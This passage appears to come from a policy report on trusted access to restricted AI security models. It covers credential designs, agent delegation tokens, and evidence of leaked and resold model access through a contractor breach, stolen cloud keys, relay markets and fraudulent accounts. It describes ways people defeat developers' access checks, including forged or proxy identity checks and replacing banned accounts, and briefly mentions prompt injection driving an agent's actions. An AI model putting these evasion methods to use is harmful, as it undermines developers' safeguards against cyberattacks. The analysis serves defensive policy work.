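That second power matters more if the whole organisation is dishonest. A criminal who got approval through a front company would receive the EFS warnings about his own activity and could learn from them what to avoid. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which may keep most front companies out, but its announcement doesn't explain what it would do if a customer ignored a serious warning. OpenAI would at least learn that a severe alert had occurred.

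OpenAI would have trouble interpreting that alert, however. A report of "exploit development, high severity" could describe an authorised test of the hospital's server or a criminal's attack on it. OpenAI would face the original dual-use problem with less information than the prompt contained. An honest customer can share the conversation to explain the alert. A criminal would probably decline, but he might also share a forged letter of permission, which OpenAI would then have to check.

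In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, says their challenges include appeals, incidents, and the question of which parts of the system each side must trust.

Separate storage may also make it harder to detect an attack that uses several customers' accounts. If a thief stole credentials from two hospitals, then used one hospital's to find a flaw and the other's to write the exploit, each hospital's records would contain half of the attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both cite misuse spread across accounts as a reason for looking beyond single requests, but neither company explains in its announcement whether its software can compare different customers' records.

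## Could a user prove approval without handing over identity documents each time?

The technology for this exists, but no developer of a leading model appears to accept such a proof for trusted access. A tester who wants to use the security models of three developers has to go through three reviews.

OpenAI ties each approval to a particular organisation, workspace and API project, and Anthropic records approvals in its own accounts. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program gives governments, healthcare providers and other important defenders early access to Gemini models for cybersecurity. Google runs its own background checks on applicants and forbids partners to share, redistribute or sell their access.

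A platform can see whether Anthropic has approved a user who enrolled through it, though it has to take Anthropic's word for this. A rival developer can't see the user's approval status at all. The forum poster whom OpenAI turned away said they already belonged to Anthropic's programme, but this apparently made no difference.

There seems to be no scheme in which developers recognise each other's approvals. The closest thing is an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed in March 2025. According to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of AI models, but it doesn't mention approved users.

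*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggests shared platforms that would host many developers' tools and check users consistently. This would mostly help small developers, who may lack the money or the stable staff to keep checking people themselves. But a platform is expensive to run, and everyone has to trust whoever runs it. People interviewed for the paper thought that some foreign researchers would find it hard to join a platform run by the US government.

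The alternative is to let the tester carry the result of a review with her.

### A credential from issue to revocation

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a standard for this called Verifiable Credentials. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles. An issuer makes signed claims about someone, a holder keeps them, and a verifier checks them. A university might issue a degree certificate, which a graduate holds and an employer verifies.

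Suppose that an accreditation body reviews a tester at the four-person firm the hospital hired, and issues her a credential as an authorised penetration tester, valid to June. Its main fields would be:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `issuer` | The accreditation body | Tells the verifier whose signature to check |
| `validFrom`, `validUntil` | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Limits how long the approval lasts |
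| `credentialSubject` | "Authorised penetration tester" | Holds the claim itself |
| `confidenceMethod` | The tester's public key | Lets her show that the credential is hers |
| `credentialStatus` | A position in a public list | Lets the issuer revoke the credential |

The body signs all of this with its own private key. The tester stores the credential in a wallet, an app for holding credentials, and her device keeps the private key that matches the public key in the table.

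Chew (2026), in *Know Your Researcher Bio*, built a prototype of such a credential for biologists at a hackathon. If Anthropic adopted a similar procedure for the tester, it would work roughly like this:

1. Anthropic's server sends her wallet a random number that it has never used before, together with Anthropic's name and the kind of access she is requesting.
2. Her wallet signs all three with her private key and returns the signature with the credential.
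3. The server checks the accreditation body's signature, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the expiry date. It also checks that Anthropic recognises this body as an issuer.
4. It checks that the credential has not expired and that the body has not revoked it.
5. It checks the tester's signature against the public key in the credential. Because she signed the random number and Anthropic's name, a thief who recorded the exchange couldn't replay it later or use it at OpenAI.
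6. It checks that the credential covers the access she wants, and then applies Anthropic's own rules.

In Chew's prototype, developers don't have to agree on whom to admit, because a verifier can still refuse a valid credential or send the case to a human reviewer.

The holder can also present credentials from several issuers together. The hospital could sign a credential that permits the firm to test certain addresses for two weeks in March. This would be much better evidence of permission than the promise Anthropic now accepts when a team applies, because it would come from the hospital and cover a specific test. Anthropic would still need to confirm that the signature was the hospital's and that the hospital owned those addresses.

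If the firm dismisses the tester in March, the accreditation body has to cancel a credential stored on her phone. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025), another W3C standard, has the issuer publish a long row of zeros and ones, with a position for each credential. To revoke hers, the body changes the 0 at her position to a 1. It can't undo this, but it can keep a separate list for temporary suspensions.

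The revocation list must have at least 131,072 positions, which take up 16 kilobytes, but it compresses to a few hundred bytes when few credentials are revoked. A verifier downloads the whole list, so the accreditation body can't tell whose credential it is checking. This protection is weaker in a small profession. If the body has accredited only 900 testers, it knows the credential belongs to one of those 900 people, however long the list is.

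Chew's prototype uses a copy of the list for at most five minutes and refuses access if it can't get a fresh one. A dismissed tester might therefore still be able to log in for up to five minutes, and the model developer would also need to end any session she had already opened. A breakdown at the accreditation body could lock out every tester it had approved.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

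The tester's credential might also contain her name, date of birth and employer. Selective disclosure lets her show that she is accredited without revealing the rest. In a common format called SD-JWT, the issuer adds a random string to each claim, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. She sends Anthropic the signed list, the one claim she wants to reveal, and that claim's random string. Anthropic hashes the two together and checks that the result is on the list. The random strings stop Anthropic from working out her date of birth by hashing every possible date.

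Anthropic already accepts something like this as proof of age. According to its *Age assurance on Claude*, a user whose account looks like a minor's can share an "over 18" attribute from an app made by the verification company Yoti. Anthropic learns only whether the user passed. But applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must still show a physical document.

Selective disclosure doesn't make the tester anonymous. She sends the same signature and hashes every time, so two developers who compared their records could see that she had visited both. The accreditation body could then tell them her name. W3C's *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025) warns that an issuer can always help trace credentials in this format.

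A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a toy example, the tester's secret is 7, and her public number is 13, the remainder after dividing 2⁷ by 23. To prove that she knows the secret, she picks a random number, say 4, and sends the verifier 2⁴, which is 16. The verifier replies with a random challenge, say 3. She multiplies her secret by the challenge, adds her random number, and sends the answer, 25. The verifier then divides both 2²⁵ and 16 × 13³ by 23. Both remainders are 8, so the verifier accepts the proof.

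The verifier knows that 25 is her random number plus three times her secret, but it can't work out the secret without the random number. An impostor could prepare an answer to one challenge in advance, but he would have to guess which one was coming. Real systems use enormous numbers, so neither guessing the challenge nor trying every possible secret is practical.

An anonymous credential applies the same idea to a longer statement. The tester proves that she has a credential signed by the accreditation body, that it covers penetration testing and that it hasn't expired, without showing the credential itself. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes how a bank's customer could prove "KYC approved" this way without revealing any personal data.

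In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed anonymous credentials that prove someone online is a real person. An issuer would give each person only one. The holder would keep the same pseudonym on any one website but have a different one on each site, and not even the issuer could link the pseudonyms.

A credential for approved testers could work the same way. The pseudonym would stay with its holder, unlike the user labels that developers send to OpenAI, which change with each new email address. If OpenAI blocked a pseudonym, a criminal couldn't get another by opening a new account.

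Progress since 2024 has been slow. Alkhraishi and colleagues report that W3C's standard for credentials based on BBS, a signature scheme suited to anonymous use, is technically complete. But W3C can't make it final until the body that sets internet standards finishes BBS. Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, observe that people have made little use of decentralised credentials.

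Breckenridge and colleagues propose a system that doesn't have to wait for institutions to start issuing credentials. A language model in a trusted environment reads authenticated data from a user's existing accounts, such as email or code, and certifies a fact about it. A freelance researcher might prove that companies had thanked her for reporting flaws, without showing anyone the emails. This could help freelancers who can't meet the requirements for Red Team Access. But a cheat could plant misleading emails in his own account to fool the model. Breckenridge and colleagues studied this kind of manipulation using a credential for product expertise based on real financial data.

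### Privacy also hides sharing

Suppose the tester lends her credential to nine friends. Whether a developer could notice depends on the design:

| Design | What a developer sees | Can two developers link her visits? | How sharing might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure with SD-JWT | The same credential each time | Yes | Unusual activity at one developer or across several |
| Anonymous credential with a pseudonym for each service | The same pseudonym each time | No | Unusual activity at one developer |
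| Fully anonymous credential | An approved user with no visible history | No | It doesn't, unless the design limits the number of uses |

With SD-JWT, a developer might notice one tester's credential being used from four countries on the same night. A fully anonymous credential would hide that pattern, because the developer would see ten visits by approved testers but couldn't tell that they all came from one credential. W3C acknowledges that zero-knowledge systems increase the risk of credential sharing.

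Pseudonyms are a reasonable compromise, but they wouldn't expose someone who found a flaw with one developer's model and wrote the exploit with another's.

Full anonymity probably isn't worth much for trusted access. The tester pays with a card, her prompts may contain the hospital's server names, and developers often keep those prompts. A developer also wants approved users to know that it can trace misuse to them. W3C accepts that some systems will need to link a person's visits to trace bad actors. The more realistic gain is that the tester would show her passport to one issuer instead of to every developer.

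Making proof easier could also lead to more demands for it. W3C expects websites that wouldn't otherwise ask for identity to start doing so once asking is easy. A model developer might start requiring a credential for security questions that anyone can ask today.

### When an AI agent acts for the user

AI agents now do much of this work. They carry out long tasks on their own and may hand parts of them to other agents. The hospital's analyst might start an agent in the evening to check the servers overnight, and the easy way to give it access is to share her own login or API key. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that a service may then be unable to tell the agent from the person, and that people will keep sharing credentials unless secure methods are also easy to use.

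*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent its own credentials, which record who authorised it and for what. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, which lets a program act on someone's account without their password, and OpenID Connect, which adds information about who that person is. It would also turn instructions in ordinary language into access rules that others can audit. *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (South, 2025) combines this approach with personhood credentials, which could show that a human is behind an agent's actions.

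For the analyst's overnight job, a delegation token would need to contain:

- a reference to her identity and her approval
- the agent's identity, including its public key
- the permitted work, such as checking patches on ten named servers with Daybreak Blue
- an expiry time, say six in the morning
- whether the agent may delegate further
- her signature, or that of a login service acting for her

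If the agent delegates work on one server to a helper, it should give the helper a narrower token than its own, perhaps one that covers only that server and lasts 20 minutes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a token format called Biscuit that allows this without contacting the issuer. Each holder can sign further restrictions into the token, and the recipient can't remove them. Biscuit is still a bearer token, so a thief could use the helper's token, but only for that server and until it expired.

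To trace a request, a verifier works back along the chain. It checks that the agent signed the helper's token, that the analyst signed the agent's token, and that an issuer it recognises signed her approval. At each link, it also checks that the new token doesn't permit more or last longer than the one before. The helper therefore has only the permissions that appear in every token, and the verifier can trace it to a person who is responsible for it. If the analyst's credential is pseudonymous, the verifier sees only a pseudonym and would need the issuer's help to get her name, which some designs rule out.

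A model developer can check the tier, the model and the time, because it handles the request. The hospital's own tools would have to enforce the limit of ten servers, because the agent connects to them on the hospital's network, where the developer can't reliably check which server it is using.

A valid chain also doesn't show that the analyst wanted what the agent did. A prompt injection in the code the agent is checking might make it attack something, and the request would still carry her authority. The tokens would show that she started the agent, but finding out what went wrong would require the agent's logs.

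*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes tying the proof more closely to what the agent is doing. Each proof would cover a specific agent, request, set of circumstances and policy, while keeping private details hidden. An agent with a proof for checking a patch couldn't reuse it to request an exploit, provided the policy distinguished the two. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a proof of concept, so it is far from being a product. NIST says work on login devices for agents, which would bind an agent to its user's identity, is still in its early phases.

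### Mistaken issuers and willing lenders

A valid signature proves that the accreditation body made a claim about the tester, but not that the claim is true. If a criminal fools the body with forged certificates, his credential passes every check that an honest tester's does.

Sharing approvals spreads such mistakes. Suppose a fraudulent applicant has a 10% chance of fooling each of three developers, and their decisions are independent. Today he has a 10% chance of getting into any one programme and a 0.1% chance of getting into all three. If the developers accepted each other's approvals, he would need to fool only one to get into all three, and his chance of doing so would be 27% (1 − 0.9³). That chance would be lower if the developers tended to make the same mistakes, as they might if they used the same firm to check documents. Sharing would also help an honest tester whom one developer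 wrongly refused, since another developer's approval would be enough.

When OpenAI found the fault in its verification and withdrew Daybreak Blue from some individuals, it only had to fix its own accounts. If the credential had been shared, the same fault would have let those people into other developers' programmes, but a single revocation could also have removed them from every programme.

Theft of the issuer's signing key would be worse than any single mistake, because the thief could issue as many credentials as they liked. W3C is working on a defence in which issuers publish fingerprints of the credentials they have issued, so that a verifier could notice a credential whose fingerprint was missing.

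Chew lists problems that a signed credential doesn't solve, including insiders, coercion, credential laundering, and people who change after their review. The prototype passed all 22 verifier tests, but these used invented applicants and a simulated proof that the holder was present. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but Chew says they don't show whether it would classify real applicants correctly.

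Binding the credential to hardware makes copying much harder. If the tester's private key stays in a physical device, as OpenAI's passkey rule already requires for individuals, her nine friends can't each have a copy. She can still lend one of them the device, though she would be without it in the meantime. Requiring her fingerprint would stop a friend from using the device alone, but she could still approve her friends' requests herself.

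A limit on use works even when the holder is willing to share the credential, and it can be enforced while the holder stays anonymous. Suppose a tester's credential allows 200 requests a day. For each request, her wallet calculates a one-time number from a secret in the credential, the date, and a counter that runs from 1 to 200, then proves in zero knowledge that it followed this rule. The developer rejects any number it has already seen, but it can't tell which numbers came from the same person. If the tester shares the credential with nine friends, all ten must share the same 200 daily requests, an average of 20 each.

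The right limit is hard to choose. A tester working by hand might manage with 200 requests, but the hospital's nightly script could need thousands. A limit high enough for the script would also allow a borrower thousands of requests, and a single working exploit might take only a few dozen.

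## How have credentials leaked, and how is access resold?

People have gained unapproved access to models in three main ways: an insider let them in, they stole a credential, or they opened an account in a false or borrowed name. Stolen credentials and false accounts also supply a large resale market. Almost all the published evidence concerns ordinary access, which any paying customer in a permitted country can get. The clearest case involving a restricted model is the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

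### An insider at a contractor

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to about 50 organisations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg cited documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members talk in a private Discord channel, where they collect information about unreleased AI models.

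The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a group gained access using the credentials of a member who did contract work for Anthropic, along with information that had become public through a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group found the model partly by guessing where Anthropic had put it.

None of these accounts describes the contractor's employer as a member of Project Glasswing. It seems to have been a supplier to Anthropic, so Anthropic's checks on Glasswing members may never have covered the person who let the others in. A model developer's trust chain includes its suppliers as well as its customers, because both hold credentials. Anthropic's later caps on users and rules about background checks apply to the organisations it approves, but its suppliers presumably work under separate contracts.

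The group had access for at least two weeks. Citing Bloomberg, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group still had access.

The group said it was curious and meant no harm. It reportedly avoided cyberattacks and gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but little evidence of what its members did during the rest of those two weeks. The only account of that comes from the members themselves, who have a reason to play it down. Anthropic may be able to check the group's requests if it kept records of what came through the vendor.

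Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, meaning the systems the vendor used for its work, and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. This statement is much weaker than the headlines suggested and doesn't quite confirm that the access took place. The Decoder also relays a claim from Bloomberg's source that the group could use several other unreleased Anthropic models. If that is true, the weakness lay in the vendor's environment as a whole and had little to do with how Anthropic guarded Mythos. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the results of its investigation, so it is unclear when the group lost access or exactly how many people were in it.

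It is also unclear whether Anthropic had noticed anything before journalists asked. A filter designed to detect cyberattacks is unlikely to flag somebody building a website, and requests made with a vendor's credentials look like the vendor's work.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because, by his estimate, thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also said that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. Nobody has produced evidence for this, and a leak through one contractor's login doesn't show that an intelligence service also got in. But an intelligence service would be better at recruiting such a contractor and, unlike the Discord group, wouldn't demonstrate its access to a reporter.

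### Stolen keys and very large bills

Security researchers call the theft of model access LLMjacking, after cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first documented cases to mid-2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) provides the fullest recent evidence. It covers break-ins that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia Pacific region.

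An intruder gets into a company's cloud account with a stolen login or key, sometimes one left in published code, then runs models at the company's expense or sells access to them. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, notes that several victims hadn't turned on the cloud's language models before an intruder did. So this could happen to the hospital even if it had never bought access to a model.

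The bills grow quickly. Sugue and Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, give these figures from Google's report:

- In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day.
- In one case, an intruder made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which is over 17 a second.
- At some organisations, charges reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.
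- One resale service left a victim with almost $1 million in model costs, while its own customers paid about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models.

Neither article makes clear which of these figures belong to the same victim. Some other coverage exaggerates. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* warns that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, but Google, in the passage it quotes, says only that they accumulate "quickly", and Muncaster quotes a figure of a day.

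The reseller could charge $60 a month because the victim was paying for the model. At that price, the service would have needed nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to cover the $1 million the victim was charged.

Google found that groups now specialise. Some break in and steal credentials, while others, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", run a gateway that pools stolen keys, measures each customer's usage and hides where requests come from. In one investigation, Google saw a group of each kind working together. Specialisation makes it easier to profit from a stolen key, because a thief without customers can pass it to someone who has them.

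Some attackers use the stolen access directly in their attacks. One intruder in Google's report installed malicious software that used a language model to determine how to carry out its instructions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes an earlier case. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud. The service's customers made fake images of real people without their consent. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom, which suggests how hard such a service is to prosecute.

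Google's cases come from organisations that called in Mandiant's investigators, so they over-represent thefts that ran up large bills, such as $100,000. A thief who wanted one working exploit might make only a few dozen requests, which would barely change the bill. The organisation would probably never notice, and Mandiant would never hear of it. Anthropic can look at the requests themselves, and it has reported that some of the misuse it saw involved credentials stolen from business customers. So quieter thefts probably do happen, but nobody has published a count of them.

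The same bias limits some of the recommended defences. Google advises companies to set spending caps, restrict what each key can do, use login methods that resist phishing and treat any unexplained activation of a model as a serious incident. The programmer Willison (2026) wants model vendors to offer strict caps that stop an application from working once its spending reaches a set amount. A cap of $500 a month would prevent a ruinous bill but still leave plenty of usage for someone who needs only one exploit.

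Attempts at theft are much more common than investigated cases. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy systems set up by Pillar Security researchers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. The researchers linked the campaign to a group that found open systems, tested them and resold access. But the decoys imitated AI systems left exposed to the internet, so getting into them may not have required a credential. Attacks on decoys also don't show how often the same attacks succeed at real companies.

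If these thieves had robbed an organisation with trusted access, what they gained would have depended on what they stole. Muncaster lists API keys, cloud logins, keys for software accounts and tokens from open sessions among the things they used. A key left in published code will stop working for Defense Access on 15 December, but an intruder who controls the approved software's cloud identity could still obtain new tokens.

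Cloud accounts that a customer has linked to an approval carry a similar risk. If the hospital had linked the account that the intruder took over, he might have gotten the approval's looser safeguards as well as the account's credit. The press coverage of Google's report doesn't mention such a case.

### Accounts in borrowed names

The largest known resale market serves people in China, where Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow the use of their models. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.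 These forwarding services are called relays or transfer stations.

A relay needs a steady supply of accounts to keep running, and developers' checks are an obstacle. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) summarises research by Zilan Qian on how suppliers get past these checks. Some suppliers register accounts in bulk, and others provide foreign phone numbers or ways to pay. Where a developer asks for identity documents, suppliers may use forgeries. If the forgeries fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to complete the check in person.

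These recruits matter for trusted access because they defeat the check without forging anything. A criminal might pay one acquaintance to sit through a selfie check, but this market already does this as a business, on a larger scale.

In late June 2026, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange 28.8 million messages with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. It accused them of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually more capable, model. Anthropic had earlier attributed more than 16 million exchanges to three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to CNAS. One network of relays ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one as soon as Anthropic disabled it.

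In the alleged Alibaba campaign, 25,000 accounts made 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, an average of about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer could easily make that many. Anthropic presumably found the campaign by noticing what many accounts had in common, since it could hardly have caught it by looking for accounts with unusually heavy use.

Anthropic gave the Alibaba figures to lawmakers while asking them to penalise Chinese AI companies, so it had an interest in reporting a large number. But it could count only the campaigns it had found, and CNAS thinks the true volume is probably much larger. The figures also don't show how many of the 25,000 accounts had passed an identity check. Anthropic doesn't ask every customer for a passport, and most of these accounts may never have required one.

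Distillation also needs far more accounts than a cyberattack, because a company that wants millions of answers has to spread its requests over thousands of accounts, while a criminal can get an exploit with one. So these cases show that people can obtain false accounts in large numbers, but not that they have obtained approved ones.

CNAS sorts the evidence that could expose such a customer into four kinds: what the prompt asks for, whose account it comes from, which network it arrives through, and how the account behaves over time. A relay can disguise the last three, because the account belongs to someone else, the relay's own servers send the request, and the unusual requests are mixed with ordinary ones about coding or translation. The model has to read the prompt, so the relay can't disguise that. The model developer therefore has to judge a request by its text, as it did before trusted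 access.

A relay can also spread a campaign over several companies, sending some requests to OpenAI, some through Microsoft and some through Amazon, so that each company sees only part of it. CNAS reports that American firms are unsure how far competition and privacy law let them share what they see. It recommends government guidance on the question and sanctions on the relays' operators.

Uren doubts this will achieve much. He expects sellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban, because there is too much money in the trade. One relay in CNAS's account lists the cost of account bans among its operating expenses. That is fairly good evidence for Uren's view, at least for ordinary accounts, because a business that budgets for bans won't close when it gets more of them unless each replacement account becomes much more expensive.

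### What buyers pay and what they get

Access to stolen or falsely registered accounts is cheap. The Financial Times reported on 26 September 2026 that Google's researchers had found dark web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. According to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions cost up to $200 a month. A 97% discount would reduce that to $6.

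*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) reports similar discounts among relays serving China. One package provided $3,333 worth of official Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (roughly $63), or about two cents per dollar of use.

| What is on sale | Price | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited use of advanced models at a victim's expense | About $60 a month | Sugue, from Google's report |
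| Access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on dark web markets | Up to 97% below the official price | IT之家, from the Financial Times |
| Claude through relays serving China | As much as 70–90% below the official price | Uren |
| The ten cheapest of 49 relays | 94–98% below the official price | Lenhard |

The prices all suggest that access costs these sellers very little, though they aren't directly comparable. For instance, Lenhard's figures are for the cheapest sellers, while Uren's are for what Chinese users of Claude may pay more generally.

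Only part of the resale market depends on leaked credentials. Willison, who read Lenhard's investigation, lists free trials, other companies' unprotected support chatbots, stolen credit cards and reversed card payments among the sources of resold access. Uren adds that relays split one subscription among several customers and sell records of customers' conversations to companies that want them for training. Much of the market is ordinary fraud against the model developer, and some of it is closer to account sharing.

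Most of the resellers' customers probably aren't attackers. Uren mentions professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a model they can't buy in their own country. The market's size is evidence of how easily access can be resold, but it is very little evidence of how much of that access is used for harm. CNAS found that the leading reseller of Claude had made more than 50,000 sales, most of which could have been to people who wanted help with their code.

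The dark web trade that Google describes is more worrying because, according to IT之家's summary, hackers there want expensive models for extortion, cyberwarfare and espionage. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that cheap access gives the hackers an economic advantage, because defenders pay full price for the same models. If the AI company bans a buyer's account, some sellers provide a new login at no extra charge, so the ban interrupts the buyer for perhaps a few minutes.

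Demand seems to rise when new models come out. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that payments from cryptocurrency wallets with suspected links to China rise in the days after an American model is released. The company, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, acknowledges that its data can't confirm why. CNAS reports that when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

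Chainalysis also surveyed 100 of these services and found that 40 accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Many customers of those 40 services may still pay through WeChat or Alipay, so the survey doesn't measure how much of the trade is paid for in cryptocurrency. The payment method makes little difference to the model developer, because the customer pays the relay and the developer never sees that payment.

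Buyers also take risks. Relay operators can usually read the requests they forward, and may sell the contents. A penetration tester who used a relay to save money could be giving a stranger a list of a client's unpatched flaws. CNAS cites a congressional committee's finding that some large relays send their traffic over the networks of state-linked Chinese telecoms companies, which are legally required to cooperate with the security services.

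Uren writes that some relays also cheat customers by charging for a leading model and sending the request to a cheaper or open-weight one, though he doesn't say how common this is. An auditor could measure it by sending the same hard questions to a relay and to the official service and comparing the answers. A single customer would have more trouble detecting it, because he sees only the reply, and a cheaper model can answer most everyday questions well enough.

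An advertisement for a restricted model is weak evidence of a leak, because the seller may be supplying a different model. Suppose a storefront offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model. A buyer might test it by asking for an exploit that ordinary models refuse to write. But the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested hardly ever refused such requests, so an answer wouldn't show that the seller had GPT-5.6-Cyber rather than a model the buyer could have downloaded free.

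### Could approved access be on sale too?

None of the cases above is a confirmed leak or resale of access under Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program. The Mythos case comes closest, but it involved Project Glasswing's model and predates the current access tiers. As far as the reports show, the stolen keys and false accounts gave ordinary access.

The lack of reported leaks of approved access is weak evidence that none have happened. Anthropic's current tiers are only two months old, and the people who would know of a leak have reasons to keep quiet. A customer that reports one may reveal its own breach of contract, and the buyer of a stolen credential wants it to keep working.

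The trade in approved access may look different, because approvals are harder to replace than ordinary accounts. An ordinary account costs a relay almost nothing to replace. An approval requires a verified name and, in the stricter tiers, evidence that takes time to build up, so a seller whose firm Anthropic had banned couldn't honour a same-day replacement guarantee. Approvals for individuals are easier to replace than those for firms. The recruits who already sit through identity checks could provide the identity document, though somebody would still have to fabricate a career in security.

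Putting such a credential in a pool would also make its theft easier to detect. If a mixer added the hospital's approved key to its stock, hundreds of strangers might use it for homework, translation and code, at all hours and in several languages. The hospital would see its bill rise, and the model developer might notice that the usage didn't fit a hospital's security team. A thief who understood what he had would more likely use it himself or sell it to one or two buyers. He could also keep the credential and sell exploits made with it. The buyers would then never use the model, and a contract's ban on resale would matter little.

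Competition from alternatives would hold down the price of resold access. Some buyers would settle for an open-weight model, or for a jailbreak that works on the public version of Claude or GPT. Those who paid for approved access would be the ones who found these alternatives inadequate, probably because they were attempting something difficult.

Such a sale would produce few of the signs that exposed the cases above. There would be no $100,000 bill to prompt a call to Mandiant, no storefront for a researcher to survey, and no cluster of 25,000 accounts. A customer that reported the misuse to OpenAI, as the August contract required, would inform only OpenAI. The public learned about the Mythos group because someone talked to a journalist.

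## How much leakage would defeat the separation of legitimate and malicious users?

Leakage defeats trusted access completely once attackers are as likely as legitimate users to have a working credential, because the developer can then no longer use credentials to tell the two groups apart. Nobody has published the figures needed to work out how close Daybreak or the Cyber Verification Program is to that point. A small calculation can still show which figures matter most, though its inputs and results are only illustrative.

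### Counting the people who shouldn't have access

The number of unauthorised users at any one time is roughly:

U = N × r × T × b

N is the number of credentials, r is the share of them that leak each year, T is the average number of years before someone revokes a leaked credential, and b is the number of people who use each leaked credential.

Suppose there are 10,000 credentials, 0.5% of them leak each year, and 20 people use each leaked one. That gives 50 leaks a year. If revocation takes a year, about 50 leaked credentials work at any given moment, and U, the number of people using them, is 1,000. If revocation takes 30 days, about four work at once and U is about 82. If it takes seven days, U is about 19.

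Many buyers of resold access just want a model, so suppose that only 5% of these users are attackers. U also leaves out malicious applicants the developer approved by mistake. Their credentials haven't leaked, so they keep their access until the developer discovers the mistake. If 100 attackers apply each year, the developer approves 5% of them, and each mistake takes a year to discover, another five attackers have access at any time.

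The table adds these two groups together. It assumes 100 attackers in total and that 90% of legitimate users have credentials. Under these assumptions, the separation fails completely when 90 of the attackers also have access.

| Time until revocation | Unauthorised users | Attackers among them | Attackers approved by mistake | Attackers with access, out of 100 | Yearly leak rate at which 90 would have access |
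|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,000 | 50 | 5 | 55 | 0.85% |
| 30 days | 82 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10% |
| Seven days | 19 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 44% |

With revocation after a year, a leak rate only slightly above the assumed 0.5% would make the credential useless as evidence. With revocation after 30 days, the leak rate would have to be about twenty times the assumed rate to have the same effect. Shortening the revocation time from 30 days to seven removes only three more attackers, because most of those left at 30 days got in through the application form. At that point the developer would gain more from better vetting than from faster revocation.

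The least certain input is the 5% share of attackers among unauthorised users, because people who only want help with homework or code have little reason to pay extra for approved access. If the share were half, 41 of the 82 unauthorised users would be attackers, and a leak rate of about 1% would cause complete failure even with revocation after 30 days.

### Why a programme can look clean and still fail

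Suppose 10,000 people want access, of whom 100 are attackers and 9,900 are legitimate users, and 90% of the legitimate users (8,910) have credentials. If 5% of the attackers get access, they are five of the programme's 8,915 users, or about 0.06%. If 50% get access, they are 50 of 8,960, or about 0.56%. More than 99% of users are legitimate in both cases, but ten times as many attackers have access in the second.

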